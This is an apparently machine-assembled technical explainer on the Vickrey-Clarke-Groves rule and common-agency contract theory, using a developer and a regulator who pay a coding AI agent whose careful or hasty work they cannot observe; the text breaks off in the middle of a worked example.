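# Truthful payments for several overseers of one AI agent: the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule when actions are hidden

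## The problem: several overseers, one agent, and reasons to misreport

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule is a method from economics for making one decision on behalf of several parties, each of which privately knows how much the decision matters to it. Each party reports how much it values each option. A coordinator picks the option with the highest reported total, and each party pays for any loss its report caused the others. With these payments, no party can do better by lying than by telling the truth. Economists developed the rule between 1961 and 1973 for markets, public works and large firms. The rule is relevant to AI because one AI system often answers to several parties, such as the company that built it and the authority that regulates it. These parties may want different behaviour from the system, and each has reasons to misreport what it wants.

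Economists call a party that cares about someone else's work a principal, and whoever does the work an agent. Here the agent is an AI system, and the principals are its overseers.

### A coding agent with two overseers

Suppose a developer and a regulator oversee an AI agent that writes and deploys software. Hasty work costs the agent nothing and gives a clean result (no incident follows) with probability 0.5. Careful work costs it 1 and gives a clean result with probability 0.9. The cost stands for whatever makes careful work less attractive to the agent, such as the computing time that extra tests use. Each overseer would pay something for a clean result and nothing for an incident. They see only whether an incident occurred, not how the agent worked.

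The choice between haste and care is a hidden action, and the clean result or the incident is the outcome. The outcome is only weak evidence of the action. An overseer who initially thought haste and care equally likely would put the chance of careful work at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%, after a clean result, and at about 17% after an incident. Economists call this problem moral hazard: the agent bears the cost of effort, while the overseers get the benefit but cannot check the effort directly. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, describe it as an obstacle to any delegation, whether to people or to AI.

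An overseer's valuation is what a clean result is worth to it, and its report is what it says the result is worth. The two can differ because nobody else can look up the valuation. In the model from *Incomplete Information VCG Contracts for Common Agency* (Alon, Lavi and colleagues, 2021), everyone knows the possible actions, their costs and the probability of each outcome under each action, and everyone sees the outcome. Only the agent knows which action it took, and each overseer alone knows its own valuation.

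The welfare of an action is the overseers' total expected value from it minus the agent's cost. If both overseers value a clean result at 1.5, careful work yields 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 and hasty work yields 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so care is better. Care raises the chance of a clean result by 0.4 and costs 1, so it is worthwhile whenever the two valuations add up to more than 2.5. A coordinator can compute only declared welfare, which uses the overseers' reports in place of their valuations.

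*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) gives the standard model of this arrangement, in which several principals with conflicting preferences try to influence one agent whose action they cannot see. Its example is a firm that several levels of government tax at once. Each government wants to raise revenue and perhaps also to make the firm pollute less, but none can observe what the firm does. The paper distinguishes cases where the principals chose to hand a decision to the agent from cases where the agent holds the decision anyway and others try to influence it. The coding agent partly fits both descriptions, because the developer gave it the job, while the regulator has to deal with the results without having made that choice.

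### Why an overseer would misreport

Suppose first that the coordinator asks for reports, believes them and charges nothing. The regulator values a clean result at 1.5 and reports that truthfully. The developer's true value is 0.5. If the developer is honest too, the total is 2, below the threshold of 2.5, so the coordinator orders hasty work and the developer's expected value is 0.25. If the developer claims 1.5 instead, the total becomes 3, the coordinator orders careful work, and the developer's expected value rises to 0.45. Welfare falls from 1.0 to 0.8, but the developer doesn't bear that loss because the coordinator charges it nothing.

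If overseers are charged in proportion to their reports, they can gain by understating their values instead. Suppose each overseer's true value is 1.5, and the coordinator splits the agent's cost of 1 between them in proportion to their reports. Honest overseers pay 0.5 each. If the developer reports 1.01 while the regulator stays honest, the total is 2.51, still above the 2.5 needed for careful work, and the developer pays only about 0.40. The regulator has the same incentive. If both understate this way, the total drops below 2.5 and the agent works hastily, which leaves each overseer with 0.75 instead of the 0.85 they would have had by reporting honestly. This free-rider problem arises because careful work is a shared good, which neither overseer can have without the other having it too. *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (Clarke, 1971) analysed almost the same scheme, a tax proportional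 to each person's declared demand, and found that people understate their demand and get too little of the good.

The first kind of incentive already exists in the training of language models. Developers commonly tune a model on human feedback by having annotators compare answers and fitting a reward function, which scores answers, to their choices. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), drawing on a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues, points out that annotators can gain from misreporting their preferences because a false report moves the learned reward in their favour. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) looks for a remedy within the training method. Its algorithm judges each candidate model behaviour by a cautious estimate of its median value across annotators, so one extreme report cannot change the result much. The paper also shows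 an inherent trade-off between removing the incentive to lie and getting the behaviour that serves the annotators best. These results concern incentives and don't show how often real annotators act on them. They still give a reason to consider payments, because the VCG rule achieves both honest reports and the welfare-maximizing decision.

### The VCG rule when everyone can see the action

Leave the hidden action aside for now and suppose that the coordinator can order careful or hasty work and see that the agent complies. Write bᵢ(a) for the expected value that overseer i reports for action a, and c(a) for the agent's cost. The coordinator chooses the action a* with the highest declared welfare, which is the sum of all the reports minus c(a). Now let W₋ᵢ(a) be the declared welfare of action a with overseer i's report left out, so that it covers the other overseers' reports and the agent's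 cost. Overseer i pays

pᵢ = maxₐ W₋ᵢ(a) − W₋ᵢ(a*).

The first term is the best that everyone else could have had if overseer i had not taken part. The second is what everyone else gets from the action the coordinator chose. The difference is the externality payment, which is the loss that i's report imposes on the others, so an overseer whose report doesn't change the decision pays nothing.

The proof that honesty is optimal takes only a few lines. If vᵢ(a) is overseer i's true expected value from action a, its net gain is

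vᵢ(a*) − pᵢ = [vᵢ(a*) + W₋ᵢ(a*)] − maxₐ W₋ᵢ(a).

The last term depends only on the others' reports, so i cannot affect it. The bracket is total welfare, computed from i's true value and the others' reports, and i wants the coordinator to pick the action that maximizes it. The coordinator maximizes bᵢ(a) + W₋ᵢ(a), which equals the bracket if i reports honestly, so any other report leads to an action that is no better for i and may be worse. This holds whatever the other overseers report, so i need not assume they are honest or guess what they will say. Honest reporting is therefore what economists call a dominant strategy, and a payment rule that makes it dominant for everyone is called truthful.

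Apt and Estévez-Fernández (2018), in *Sequential mechanism design*, state a more general rule, in which the first term of the payment can be any amount that depends only on the others' reports. The same proof works. The version above is Clarke's, which also ensures that an honest overseer never expects to lose by taking part, provided it values no outcome below zero. Its net gain equals the amount by which its presence raises declared welfare.

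Suppose both overseers in the example value a clean result at 1.5 and report this truthfully. The coordinator chooses careful work, which has a net value of 1.7, against 1.5 for hasty work. With only the regulator's report, the coordinator would have chosen hasty work, with a net value of 0.75, against 0.9 × 1.5 − 1 = 0.35 for careful work. The developer's report therefore lowers everyone else's total net value by 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.4, so the developer pays 0.4. The regulator pays 0.4 by the same reasoning. The table shows how the developer fares with honest and dishonest reports when the regulator reports 1.5.

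| Developer's true value | Developer's report | Action chosen | Developer pays | Developer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | careful | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | hasty | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | hasty | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | careful | 0.4 | 0.05 |

Exaggerating helped the developer when there was no charge, but now it cuts the developer's gain from 0.25 to 0.05, and understating no longer helps either. When the regulator reports 1.5, the coordinator switches to careful work once the developer's report passes 1.0. The charge for the switch is 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4, which is what the switch would be worth to a developer whose true value was exactly 1.0. The charge is the same for any report above 1.0, so the developer wants the switch only if its true value is above 1.0.

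The rule guarantees that an overseer can't gain by misreporting, but some false reports do just as well as the truth. A developer with a true value of 1.5 does equally well by reporting 1.1 or 5, since the action and the charge stay the same. Apt and Estévez-Fernández prove in general that a false report that doesn't change the decision doesn't change the overseer's payoff either. An overseer still has a reason to report truthfully, because it doesn't know the others' reports in advance and so can't tell which false reports would be harmless.

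### Where the rule came from

Vickrey, Clarke and Groves started from different problems. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, imagined a public agency that buys a commodity from every seller and resells it to every buyer. The agency needs the traders' true supply and demand to find the right price, but the traders gain by understating both. Vickrey proposed basing each trader's terms on what the market would have done if that trader had held back. The same paper proposes a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so there too the winner's own bid does not set the price.

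Clarke wanted to finance public goods without free riding, and designed charges under which a person's declaration affects what they pay only by changing how much of the good the government supplies. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) considered the head of a conglomerate who allocates resources based on reports from the managers of its subunits. A manager may gain by sending false information. Groves's solution takes each manager's own profit and adds the profit the head expects all the other subunits to make, less a constant, so that every manager cares about the whole firm and the head doesn't have to find out whether the reports were accurate.

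### What the argument assumes

Each overseer must be able to express its values in money and must care only about its expected value minus its payment. This is a tolerable approximation for a developer with a profit-and-loss account. It is much less natural for a regulator, whose reasons for wanting fewer incidents may be legal or moral, and whose budget may have little to do with how much the public stands to lose. The sum of the overseers' values also gives a dollar of the developer's value the same weight as a dollar of the regulator's.

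The rule works only if the overseers do not collude. Suppose each truly values a clean result at 0.5, so that haste is the better choice, but they agree to report 2.6 each. Either report alone is then enough to justify careful work, so neither overseer changes the decision and neither pays anything. Each gets an expected value of 0.45, instead of the 0.25 it would get if both reported honestly, and somebody else is left with the agent's cost of 1. Vickrey explicitly assumed that bidders do not collude. Clarke considered side deals among contributors to reduce their charges and thought the gains insignificant in groups of more than about ten, but the coding agent has only two overseers.

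The coordinator should collect the reports simultaneously, or at least under seal. Apt and Estévez-Fernández show that when participants report one after another and can see earlier reports, honesty remains a dominant strategy, but other strategies can become dominant too.

In the example, the overseers together pay 0.8 while careful work costs the agent 1, so an outside source has to supply the other 0.2. Vickrey found a similar gap in his own scheme, where a marketing agency would pay sellers more than it took from buyers. He doubted that the full scheme could ever justify its cost to the public.

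The assumption that matters most for an AI agent is that the chosen action actually happens. Vickrey's agency decides the trades itself, and Clarke assumes that the chosen quantity gets produced. *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) expressly limits its description of the Groves and Clarke payments to the case of complete observability. The coding agent, however, chooses its own action out of sight. Suppose the two overseers honestly report 1.5 and pay 0.4 each, and the coordinator gives the agent a flat fee of 1 for careful work. The agent can keep the fee and work hastily, which leaves each overseer with 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.35. A developer who expected this would have done better to report 0.5, pay nothing and get the same hasty work for a net gain of 0.75, so honest reporting is no longer the best policy even though the payment formula hasn't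 changed.

Anyone who wants to use the VCG rule on such an agent first has to answer two questions. One is whether a payment rule can still make the overseers report truthfully when the action is hidden and payments can depend only on outcomes. Alon and colleagues prove that it can, using an extension called "incomplete information VCG" (IIVCG) contracts, though these contracts have conditions of their own. The other is whether the overseers of a real AI system can verify its outcomes, which means establishing whether an incident occurred in a way that they all accept and that payments can depend on. The economic models assume that they can.

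## Choosing the contract: separate offers or one joint payment rule

Whoever sets up payments for a shared agent has to decide whether each overseer's payment should depend on what the other overseers report. With separate offers, each overseer promises the agent an amount for each outcome and pays the amount promised for the outcome that occurs, regardless of what the others report. Economists call these offers first-price contracts, after auctions in which the winner pays its own bid. With a joint rule such as VCG, the overseers report what each outcome is worth to them, and a formula calculates each overseer's payment from the outcome and all the reports.

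Separate offers are the natural starting point because they need no coordinator and most of the economic literature on shared agents studies them. They also cover the agent's costs, because an agent won't take a costly action unless the offers make it worthwhile. VCG charges can fall short of those costs, as they did by 0.2 for the coding agent.

### Separate offers when everyone can see the action

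Suppose the developer and the regulator can see how the coding agent works and can pay for careful work directly. Each values a clean result at 1.5, so careful work is worth 1.35 to each of them and hasty work 0.75. Careful work costs the agent 1. If each overseer offers 0.5 for careful work and nothing for hasty work, the agent is just willing to take care, and each overseer keeps 0.85. An overseer that cut its offer would get hasty work and keep only 0.75. These offers are an equilibrium because nobody gains by changing its own choice alone. The equilibrium is also efficient, because careful work has the highest welfare.

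It is also an equilibrium for both to offer zero. If the regulator offers nothing, the developer would have to pay the full cost of 1 for an improvement worth 0.6 to it, so it offers nothing either. *Games Played through Agents* (Prat and Rustichini, 2001) gives an example with the same structure, in which two principals each gain 2 from an action that costs the agent 3. They get the action if each offers 1.5, but offering zero each is also an equilibrium.

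Bernheim and Whinston studied this problem in what they called menu auctions, where each bidder names a price for every action the auctioneer might take. In their example, a seller can split an object in two. Bidder A values the first piece at 6, the second at 5 and the whole at 8. Bidder B values them at 5, 6 and 7. The best division gives A the first piece and B the second, for a total value of 12. But if both bid 7 for the whole object and nothing for the pieces, A gets everything, the total value is 8, and neither bidder can gain by changing only its own bids. A would have to offer at least 7 for the first piece, which it values at 6, because B has offered nothing for the second.

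Their way out is to look only at equilibria in which the offers reflect the bidders' relative preferences. Write gᵢ(a) for the value of action a to overseer i, and uᵢ for what i keeps in equilibrium after paying. The offer is "truthful" in their sense if, for every action,

fᵢ(a) = max(0, gᵢ(a) − uᵢ).

An overseer that values one action 0.3 more than another therefore offers 0.3 more for it, unless the formula would make an offer negative. The offers of 0.5 for careful work satisfy this condition, but the offers of zero do not, because an overseer that keeps 0.75 from hasty work should be willing to offer 1.35 − 0.75 = 0.6 for careful work. If both overseers did so, the total of 1.2 would more than cover the agent's cost.

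Bernheim and Whinston prove that truthful equilibria always exist and are always efficient. Whatever the others offer, at least one of an overseer's best responses is truthful, so it loses nothing by making only truthful offers. Their strongest argument for expecting truthful equilibria applies when overseers can talk to one another but cannot sign binding agreements. These equilibria survive any deviation that a group of overseers could agree on and would then stick to, and every equilibrium that survives all such deviations is efficient. *Truthful Equilibria in Generalized Common Agency Models* (Boultzis, 2020) extends the efficiency result to some cases where one overseer's spending directly affects another's welfare.

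"Truthful" here does not mean that honesty is a dominant strategy. The formula fixes the differences between an overseer's offers for different actions, but the overseer still has to choose their overall level, and the best level depends on what the others do. If the regulator offers 0.6 for careful work, the developer should offer 0.4, but if the regulator offers 1, the developer should offer nothing. A developer that offered its full value for each action would keep nothing. In the Groves and Clarke schemes, by contrast, adding the same amount to a participant's report for every action changes neither the decision nor the payment. Bernheim and Whinston attribute the difference in incentives to this.

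To find the right level, overseers need to know a good deal about each other's values. Bernheim and Whinston assume that bidders know each other's values fully, and consider this a fair approximation for construction firms that know each other's costs. The assumption fits a developer and a regulator poorly because their values are private.

The efficiency result also depends on having only one agent. In one of Prat and Rustichini's games, a change happens only if two agents both approve it. One principal gains y if they do, and another gains x if either refuses, where x is less than y but more than half of it. Suppose y = 3 and x = 2. The change produces more value, but its opponent needs only one refusal and would pay up to 2 for it. To prevent a refusal, the supporter would have to offer each agent at least 2, or 4 in total, for a change worth 3. Every equilibrium of this game is inefficient,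 even if payments to one agent can depend on what the other does.

Prat and Rustichini give a general test for whether offers that reflect relative preferences can sustain a given outcome. The test assigns weights to each principal's possible departures from the outcome, so that every principal has the same total weight on each change in an agent's action. The outcome passes if no such weighting gives the departures a total gain, counting the agents' costs. In the game above, the supporter loses 3 if both agents refuse, while the opponent gains 2 if only one agent refuses, which can happen in two ways. With equal weights, the departures give a total gain of 4 − 3 = 1, so the outcome fails. With only one agent, every efficient outcome passes, which is Bernheim and Whinston's result.

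### Stuck at a bad equilibrium

Alon and colleagues use two ratios to measure how much welfare can be lost when overseers make separate offers to one agent. The price of anarchy is the welfare of the worst equilibrium divided by the highest possible welfare. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium.

Their example for the price of anarchy has n overseers and three actions, each of which leads to its own outcome for certain. The version here uses n = 12 and convenient numbers. Overseer 1 values only the third outcome, which is worth 1.2 to it and costs the agent 0.2. Overseer 2 values only the second, which is worth 1.1 to it and costs the agent 0.1. The other ten each value only the first outcome, at 1, and it costs the agent nothing. The best action is the one that leads to the first outcome, with a welfare of 10.

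Suppose that overseers 1 and 2 offer their full values and the other ten offer nothing. The agent earns 1 after costs from either offer, and under the model's tie-breaking rule it takes the costlier action, which serves overseer 1. Welfare is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1. If all ten offered 0.11, the agent would switch and each of them would keep 0.89. But any one of them acting alone would have to offer more than 1 for an outcome worth 1 to it, so none does. In general, the overseers get a welfare of 1 when n − 2 was available, and the ratio of achieved to available welfare falls towards zero as n grows.

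The overseers fail here only because they don't coordinate. The agent's action isn't hidden, since the outcome reveals it. Bernheim and Whinston's condition rules out this kind of failure, because each of the ten overseers keeps nothing in the bad equilibrium and so would truthfully offer 1. If the overseers could talk, they might well solve the problem themselves, but they would still have to agree on how to split the payment. Alon and colleagues note that economists have long struggled to explain how overseers who make separate offers would settle on an equilibrium.

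With the VCG rule and honest reports, the agent serves the ten, and nobody pays anything, because no single report changes the decision.

### When no separate offer is good enough

The example for the price of stability has a single overseer, so coordination between overseers cannot be the problem. The agent has q actions, and there are two outcomes, one better than the other. Action i leads to the better outcome with probability γ^(q−i), where γ is below 1/q, so the last action produces it for certain. The overseer values the worse outcome at q and the better one at q + γ^(1−q). Costs rise so that each step to a higher action adds almost 1 to welfare. The overseer cannot offer less than q for either outcome, because everyone knows that it values each at q or more.

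With q = 2 and γ = 0.25, a valid version of the example has these numbers:

| | Free action | Costly action |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the better outcome | 0.25 | 1 |
| Cost to the agent | 0 | 2.3 |
| Overseer's expected value | 3 | 6 |
| Welfare | 3 | 3.7 |
| Lowest expected payment under a separate offer | 2 | 5.07 |
| What the overseer keeps | 1 | 0.93 |

The costly action would raise welfare by 0.7, but the overseer prefers the free one. The free action also produces the better outcome a quarter of the time, so to make the agent take the costly action, the overseer has to pay about 3.07 more for the better outcome than for the worse one. The agent would then get 3.07 more for work that costs it 2.3, a gain of 0.77. This is more than the rise in welfare, so the overseer would lose about 0.07.

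In the general version, with q actions, the agent takes the free action in every equilibrium. Welfare is then q + 1, while the best action gives at least 2q − 1, so separate offers achieve at most (q + 1)/(2q − 1) of the optimum. With two actions this bound is 1, which rules nothing out, although the numbers above give a ratio of about 0.81. With ten actions the bound is 11/19, or about 58%, and it approaches one half as q grows. Alon and colleagues do not know whether the ratio is lower in other examples.

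The coding agent has the same problem once its work is hidden. The overseers can then pay only for a clean result, and the agent takes care only if their offers total at least 2.5. The expected payment is 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, for work that costs 1. Even if the developer and the regulator merged into one overseer that valued a clean result at 3, it would expect to keep 0.45 by paying for care and 1.5 by paying nothing. The efficient equilibrium from the visible case therefore no longer exists, and communication between the overseers cannot restore it.

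A joint rule can do better because an overseer's payment no longer has to equal its offer. In the two-action example, the contract that Alon and colleagues construct pays the agent about 1.23 after the worse outcome and 4.3 after the better one. The difference is still 3.07, so the agent is willing to take the costly action. But the overseer's expected payment is now 4.3, a fixed 2 plus the agent's cost, and it keeps 1.7. With the free action it would pay 2 and keep 1. The overseer therefore receives the whole welfare gain of 0.7 and has no reason to hide its true value. This works only because the overseer is certain to value each outcome at 2 or more. If that minimum were below about 0.77, the same method would require the agent to pay the overseer after the worse outcome.

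Separate offers can still be useful when actions are hidden, especially if the overseers don't know the exact odds. Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, considers principals who know only the average result of each level of effort. Zuo shows how to replace any set of separate contracts with affine ones that improve every principal's worst-case payoff. An affine contract pays a fixed amount plus a rate for each measured result, so its expected payment depends only on the averages and not on the unknown odds. The theorem concerns the principals' own payoffs and does not make them reveal their values. It also adds nothing in the coding example, where every contract is already affine because there are only two outcomes.

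### Contracts that depend on other contracts

A joint rule makes one overseer's payment depend on what the others submit. Economists had already studied a much broader class of such arrangements, called contractible contracts, which includes a shop's promise to match any competitor's price. Peters and Szentes (2009), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, use the example of Pennsylvania, which exempts out-of-state workers from its income tax if their home state has a reciprocal agreement. If the other state exempted Pennsylvanians unconditionally, Pennsylvania would gain by taxing that state's residents anyway, so the other state's exemption must depend on Pennsylvania's, which depends on the other state's, and so on without end.

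Loosely written contracts of this sort can also be ambiguous or impossible to fulfil, as when two firms each promise to charge less than the other. Peters and Szentes avoid this by requiring each contract to be a text in a formal language, where every text has its own code number. They then construct a contract that grants the exemption only if the other state's contract has the same code number. If both states sign this contract, both grant the exemption, but if only one signs it, that state taxes.

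This flexibility has drawbacks. When everyone's values are known, such contracts can support almost any result that leaves each party at least as well off as it could be against the others' harshest response, and many of those results are wasteful. When values are private, the contracts can support fewer results than a central designer could. Szentes (2015), in *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems*, adds that the contracts help principals collude. In a model where each agent can deal with only one principal, principals who would otherwise compete can act like a monopolist. Szentes cites a 1991 study by Hess and Gerstner of supermarkets in North Carolina, where one chain's price-matching promise led to coordinated prices and left consumers worse off. Szentes recommends prohibiting contracts that depend on other contracts in such markets.

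VCG contracts keep the dependence but fix its form in advance, so the overseers choose only what to report or offer. Lavi and Shamash (2022), in *Principal-agent VCG contracts*, applied them to Prat and Rustichini's setting, where actions are visible, the principals know each other's values and there may be several agents. Every game that has an efficient equilibrium with separate offers also has one with VCG contracts, and so do some games that have none with separate offers. Yet for any fixed number of principals from two upwards, the worst-case welfare loss across all games is the same for both kinds of contract. (Both results concern equilibria in which nobody randomizes.)

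So the gain is that good equilibria become available, though bad ones can remain. Even the example with twelve overseers has a bad equilibrium under the VCG rule. If overseer 1 reports 100 for its favourite outcome and everyone else reports zero, the agent serves overseer 1 and welfare is again 1. None of the others can gain by changing its report, since it would have to outbid 100 and pay accordingly. This equilibrium is less worrying than its counterpart under separate offers, because each of the ten can report its true value of 1 without any risk of doing worse, and none of them has such a safe choice under separate offers. If all ten report truthfully, overseer 1 can no longer gain by exaggerating.

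### What a joint rule needs in practice

Someone has to run the rule. In Alon and colleagues' model, the overseers report simultaneously, the agent sees the reports and chooses an action, and each overseer pays after the outcome is known. Alon and colleagues suggest that an online platform could act as the intermediary, as freelancing sites already do when they control how prices are set between a worker and several clients. For the coding agent, this could be the company that hosts it, provided that company isn't also an overseer. Otherwise, a developer running the scheme could read the regulator's report before submitting its own.

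The intermediary must also be able to collect the overseers' payments. An overseer that has already received its clean result has an incentive to dispute the bill, so it would be sensible to require deposits before the agent starts work. Side payments are another risk, because an agent that can accept them responds to the total it receives, not just the joint rule. In the two-action example, the joint rule leaves the agent indifferent between the free and the costly action, so even a tiny side payment for the free action would make the agent switch to it.

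Smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that make payments automatically, could do part of this work. The abstract of a talk by Ron Lavi, in a16z crypto's *Algorithmic contract theory and contractible contracts*, notes that they resemble contractible contracts and suggests the connection as a research topic. A smart contract could hold the deposits and apply the formula, so nobody would have to trust the other overseers to pay. It would still need a reliable source of information about which outcome occurred.

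## Computing truthful payments when only outcomes are seen

When the coding agent's work is hidden, the coordinator can base payments only on the outcome, with one amount for a clean result and another for an incident. Alon and colleagues show how to set these amounts so that the agent chooses the action with the highest declared welfare and no overseer gains by misreporting. Their IIVCG contracts extend the VCG contracts of Lavi and Shamash, which require visible actions. Shi, Lavi and Zhang (2026), in *BROCADE*, write that hidden actions with private values remain a largely open problem, on which economists have made little progress since Bernheim and Whinston took it up in 1986. They cite IIVCG contracts as the advance for a single agent.

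### What everyone has to know

The coordinator announces the payment rule before the overseers report. Each overseer reports a list with one value for each outcome. In the coding example, this list reduces to a single number, the value of a clean result. If the possible outcomes were a clean result, a minor bug and a data leak, an overseer could also lie about how much worse the leak is than the bug, and the payments would have to make that lie unprofitable too.

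The coordinator needs the publicly known costs and probabilities both to find the best action and to calculate the payments. Shi and colleagues also make the demanding assumption that everyone knows these numbers, for projects with several agents. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) count the need for exact costs and probabilities as a drawback of contracts that maximize a single principal's profit, especially since small errors in these numbers can change the best contract.

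An AI agent's hidden action might be its choice of model and computing effort. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), for example, the agent decides which of two models to run and how many tokens to spend. A developer could estimate the costs and success rates of such choices from repeated test runs, but the estimates would be reliable only if the real tasks resembled the test tasks. A later section covers what happens when the probabilities are wrong.

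The agent is assumed to choose the action with the highest expected payment minus cost, and the overseers are assumed to foresee this. If two actions are equally good for the agent, it takes the one with the higher declared welfare. In their 2024 survey, Dütting and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect "hyper-rationality" from programmed agents, more so than from people. Their 2026 introduction is more guarded and lists shifting assumptions about rationality among the new problems that AI agents raise.

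### Two conditions and a proof

As before, vᵢ(a) is overseer i's true expected value from action a, and a* is the action with the highest declared welfare. W₋ᵢ(a) is the declared welfare of action a without overseer i's report, and it includes the agent's cost. An IIVCG contract is one that meets two conditions:

1. Whatever the overseers report, a* is the action that the agent chooses.
2. Overseer i's expected payment is hᵢ(b₋ᵢ) − W₋ᵢ(a*), where the term hᵢ can depend on the other overseers' reports, b₋ᵢ, but not on i's own.

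The proof that such a contract is truthful takes four steps:

1. Overseer i's expected net gain is vᵢ(x) minus its expected payment, where x is the action that the agent really takes.
2. The agent's best response to the payments is a*, by the first condition, so x = a*.
3. By the second condition, the net gain is therefore vᵢ(a*) + W₋ᵢ(a*) − hᵢ(b₋ᵢ).
4. The rest is the argument for the ordinary VCG rule: overseer i cannot influence hᵢ, and an honest report leads to the action that maximizes the other two terms.

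The second step is new. When the action was visible, the coordinator made sure that a* happened, but now the agent must have an incentive to choose it. The agent must also have an incentive to choose the action that a false report would call for, or else an overseer might profit from a lie because the agent responds to it in an unexpected way. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy with respect to the other overseers, who may report anything, but it depends on the agent's behaviour.

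### Why there is no other formula

Alon and colleagues prove that every truthful contract is an IIVCG contract, as long as the agent must always maximize declared welfare and each overseer's possible valuations form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two possible valuations is also possible. Under these conditions, a designer cannot find a different truthful rule that would, say, collect more money.

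The coding agent example shows why. Suppose again that the regulator reports 1.5, so the coordinator wants hasty work if the developer reports a value below 1.0 and careful work if it reports one above. The developer's expected payment must be the same for all reports that lead to the same action, because otherwise the developer would choose the report with the smallest payment. Its net gain must therefore rise with its true value at a rate equal to the chance of a clean result, which is 0.5 under hasty work and 0.9 under careful work. At a value of exactly 1.0, the developer must be indifferent between the two actions, or it would lie to get the one it preferred. An honest developer's gain must therefore rise by 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7 as its value goes from 0.5 to 1.5. The VCG rule produced the same increase when actions were visible, from 0.25 to 0.95. The designer can choose only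 the starting level of the gain, which is set by the term h.

The general proof reduces to this one-dimensional case. It defines h as the expected payment plus W₋ᵢ(a*) and shows that h doesn't depend on overseer i's own report. A straight line connects any two valuations the overseer might have, and by convexity every point on it is also a possible valuation. At each point, an honest report maximizes welfare, because the agent chooses a*. It also maximizes welfare minus h, because the contract is truthful. As the true valuation moves along the line, both maxima change at the same rate as the chosen action's value to the overseer. Their difference is h, so h is constant along the line. Since the two valuations were arbitrary, h is the same for every valuation the overseer might have.

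The lemma behind this last step comes from Holmstrom's *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (1979), which proved that Groves's payments are the only truthful and efficient ones whenever the set of possible valuations is "smoothly connected", as every convex set is. This extended earlier results by Green and Laffont and by Walker. Alon and colleagues add an agent, include its cost in welfare, and apply the lemma to expected payments for an action the agent chooses itself. In a related result for several agents, Shi and colleagues show that payments can make a rule truthful if and only if a principal's chance of benefiting from the project never falls when it bids more. In the coding example, that chance rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

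Holmstrom also gave an example in which the valuations are not connected and the payments are no longer unique. Something similar happens here if everyone knows that a clean result is worth either 0 or 3 to the developer. With the regulator at 1.5, the VCG rule charges the developer 0.4 for the switch to careful work. The switch is worth 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to a developer who values a clean result at 3 and nothing to one who values it at 0, so any charge between 0 and 1.2 would keep both honest. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) shows how to collect the most revenue from such gaps, using prices that depend more closely on the chosen decision than Groves's do. But the uniqueness theorem applies unless the coordinator has very good grounds for ruling out every value between 0 and 3.

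The theorem doesn't cover rules that sometimes accept the wrong action. For example, a coordinator that ignored all reports and always paid for careful work would give nobody a reason to lie, but the care would sometimes not be worth its cost.

### From an average payment to a bill

The two conditions fix what each overseer pays on average. A bill has to state an amount for each outcome, and Alon and colleagues prove that in every IIVCG contract this amount has the form

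tᵢ(b, o) = hᵢ(b₋ᵢ) − Wel(b₋ᵢ, wᵢ) + wᵢ(o).

Here tᵢ(b, o) is what overseer i pays the agent after outcome o when the reports are b. The list wᵢ gives a non-negative amount for each outcome. Wel(b₋ᵢ, wᵢ) is the declared welfare of a* with wᵢ in place of overseer i's report, so it equals W₋ᵢ(a*) plus the expected value of wᵢ.

Only the last term depends on the outcome, so only that term affects what the agent does. The agent responds to the sum of the overseers' lists, so the designer must choose lists whose sum makes a* the agent's best choice. For the coding agent, the sum must be at least 2.5 higher after a clean result than after an incident if the coordinator wants careful work. If it wants hasty work, the difference can be at most 2.5.

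The middle term cancels the expected value of wᵢ, so the choice of w doesn't affect anyone's average payment when the agent chooses a*. The term h shifts all of an overseer's payments by the same amount, which does not change the agent's incentives. *Providing Certainty* (2026) makes the same point about standard models without limited liability, where a principal can cut the agent's wage equally for every level of output and get the same work.

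A suitable w always exists, even though some actions cannot be motivated by payments that depend on outcomes. An action is impossible to motivate exactly when some mix of other actions produces the same outcome probabilities at a lower average cost, a condition Dütting and colleagues take from a 1991 paper by Hermalin and Katz. Careful work with a useless extra step, at a cost of 1.5, would be such an action. It could never be a*, because plain careful work gives the overseers the same value at a cost of 1. To motivate an action with the highest declared welfare, the designer can set each wᵢ equal to overseer i's report, so that the agent weighs its cost against everything the overseers say they would gain. *Technical Note—Incomplete Information VCG Contracts for Common Agency* (Alon, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the theory, states that every common agency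 setting has a truthful and welfare-maximizing contract.

### The externality version for the coding agent

The most familiar choice of h is Clarke's, the best that everyone else could have had without overseer i. Combined with wᵢ = bᵢ, it gives what Alon and colleagues call the auction-inspired contract:

tᵢ(b, o) = maxₐ W₋ᵢ(a) − Wel(b) + bᵢ(o),

where Wel(b) is the declared welfare of a* with all reports included. Each overseer's expected payment is then its externality payment, exactly as when actions are visible. The lecture notes *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism* explain what singles out Clarke's term from all the others: it follows from the requirement that honest participants never expect to lose, together with the wish not to pay anyone for taking part.

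Suppose a clean result is worth 3 to the developer and 4 to the regulator, and both report honestly. The coordinator's calculation goes like this:

- With both reports, careful work has a declared welfare of 0.9 × 7 − 1 = 5.3, and hasty work 0.5 × 7 = 3.5. The coordinator wants careful work.
- Without the developer, careful work has 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 and hasty work 2.0, so the best is 2.6.
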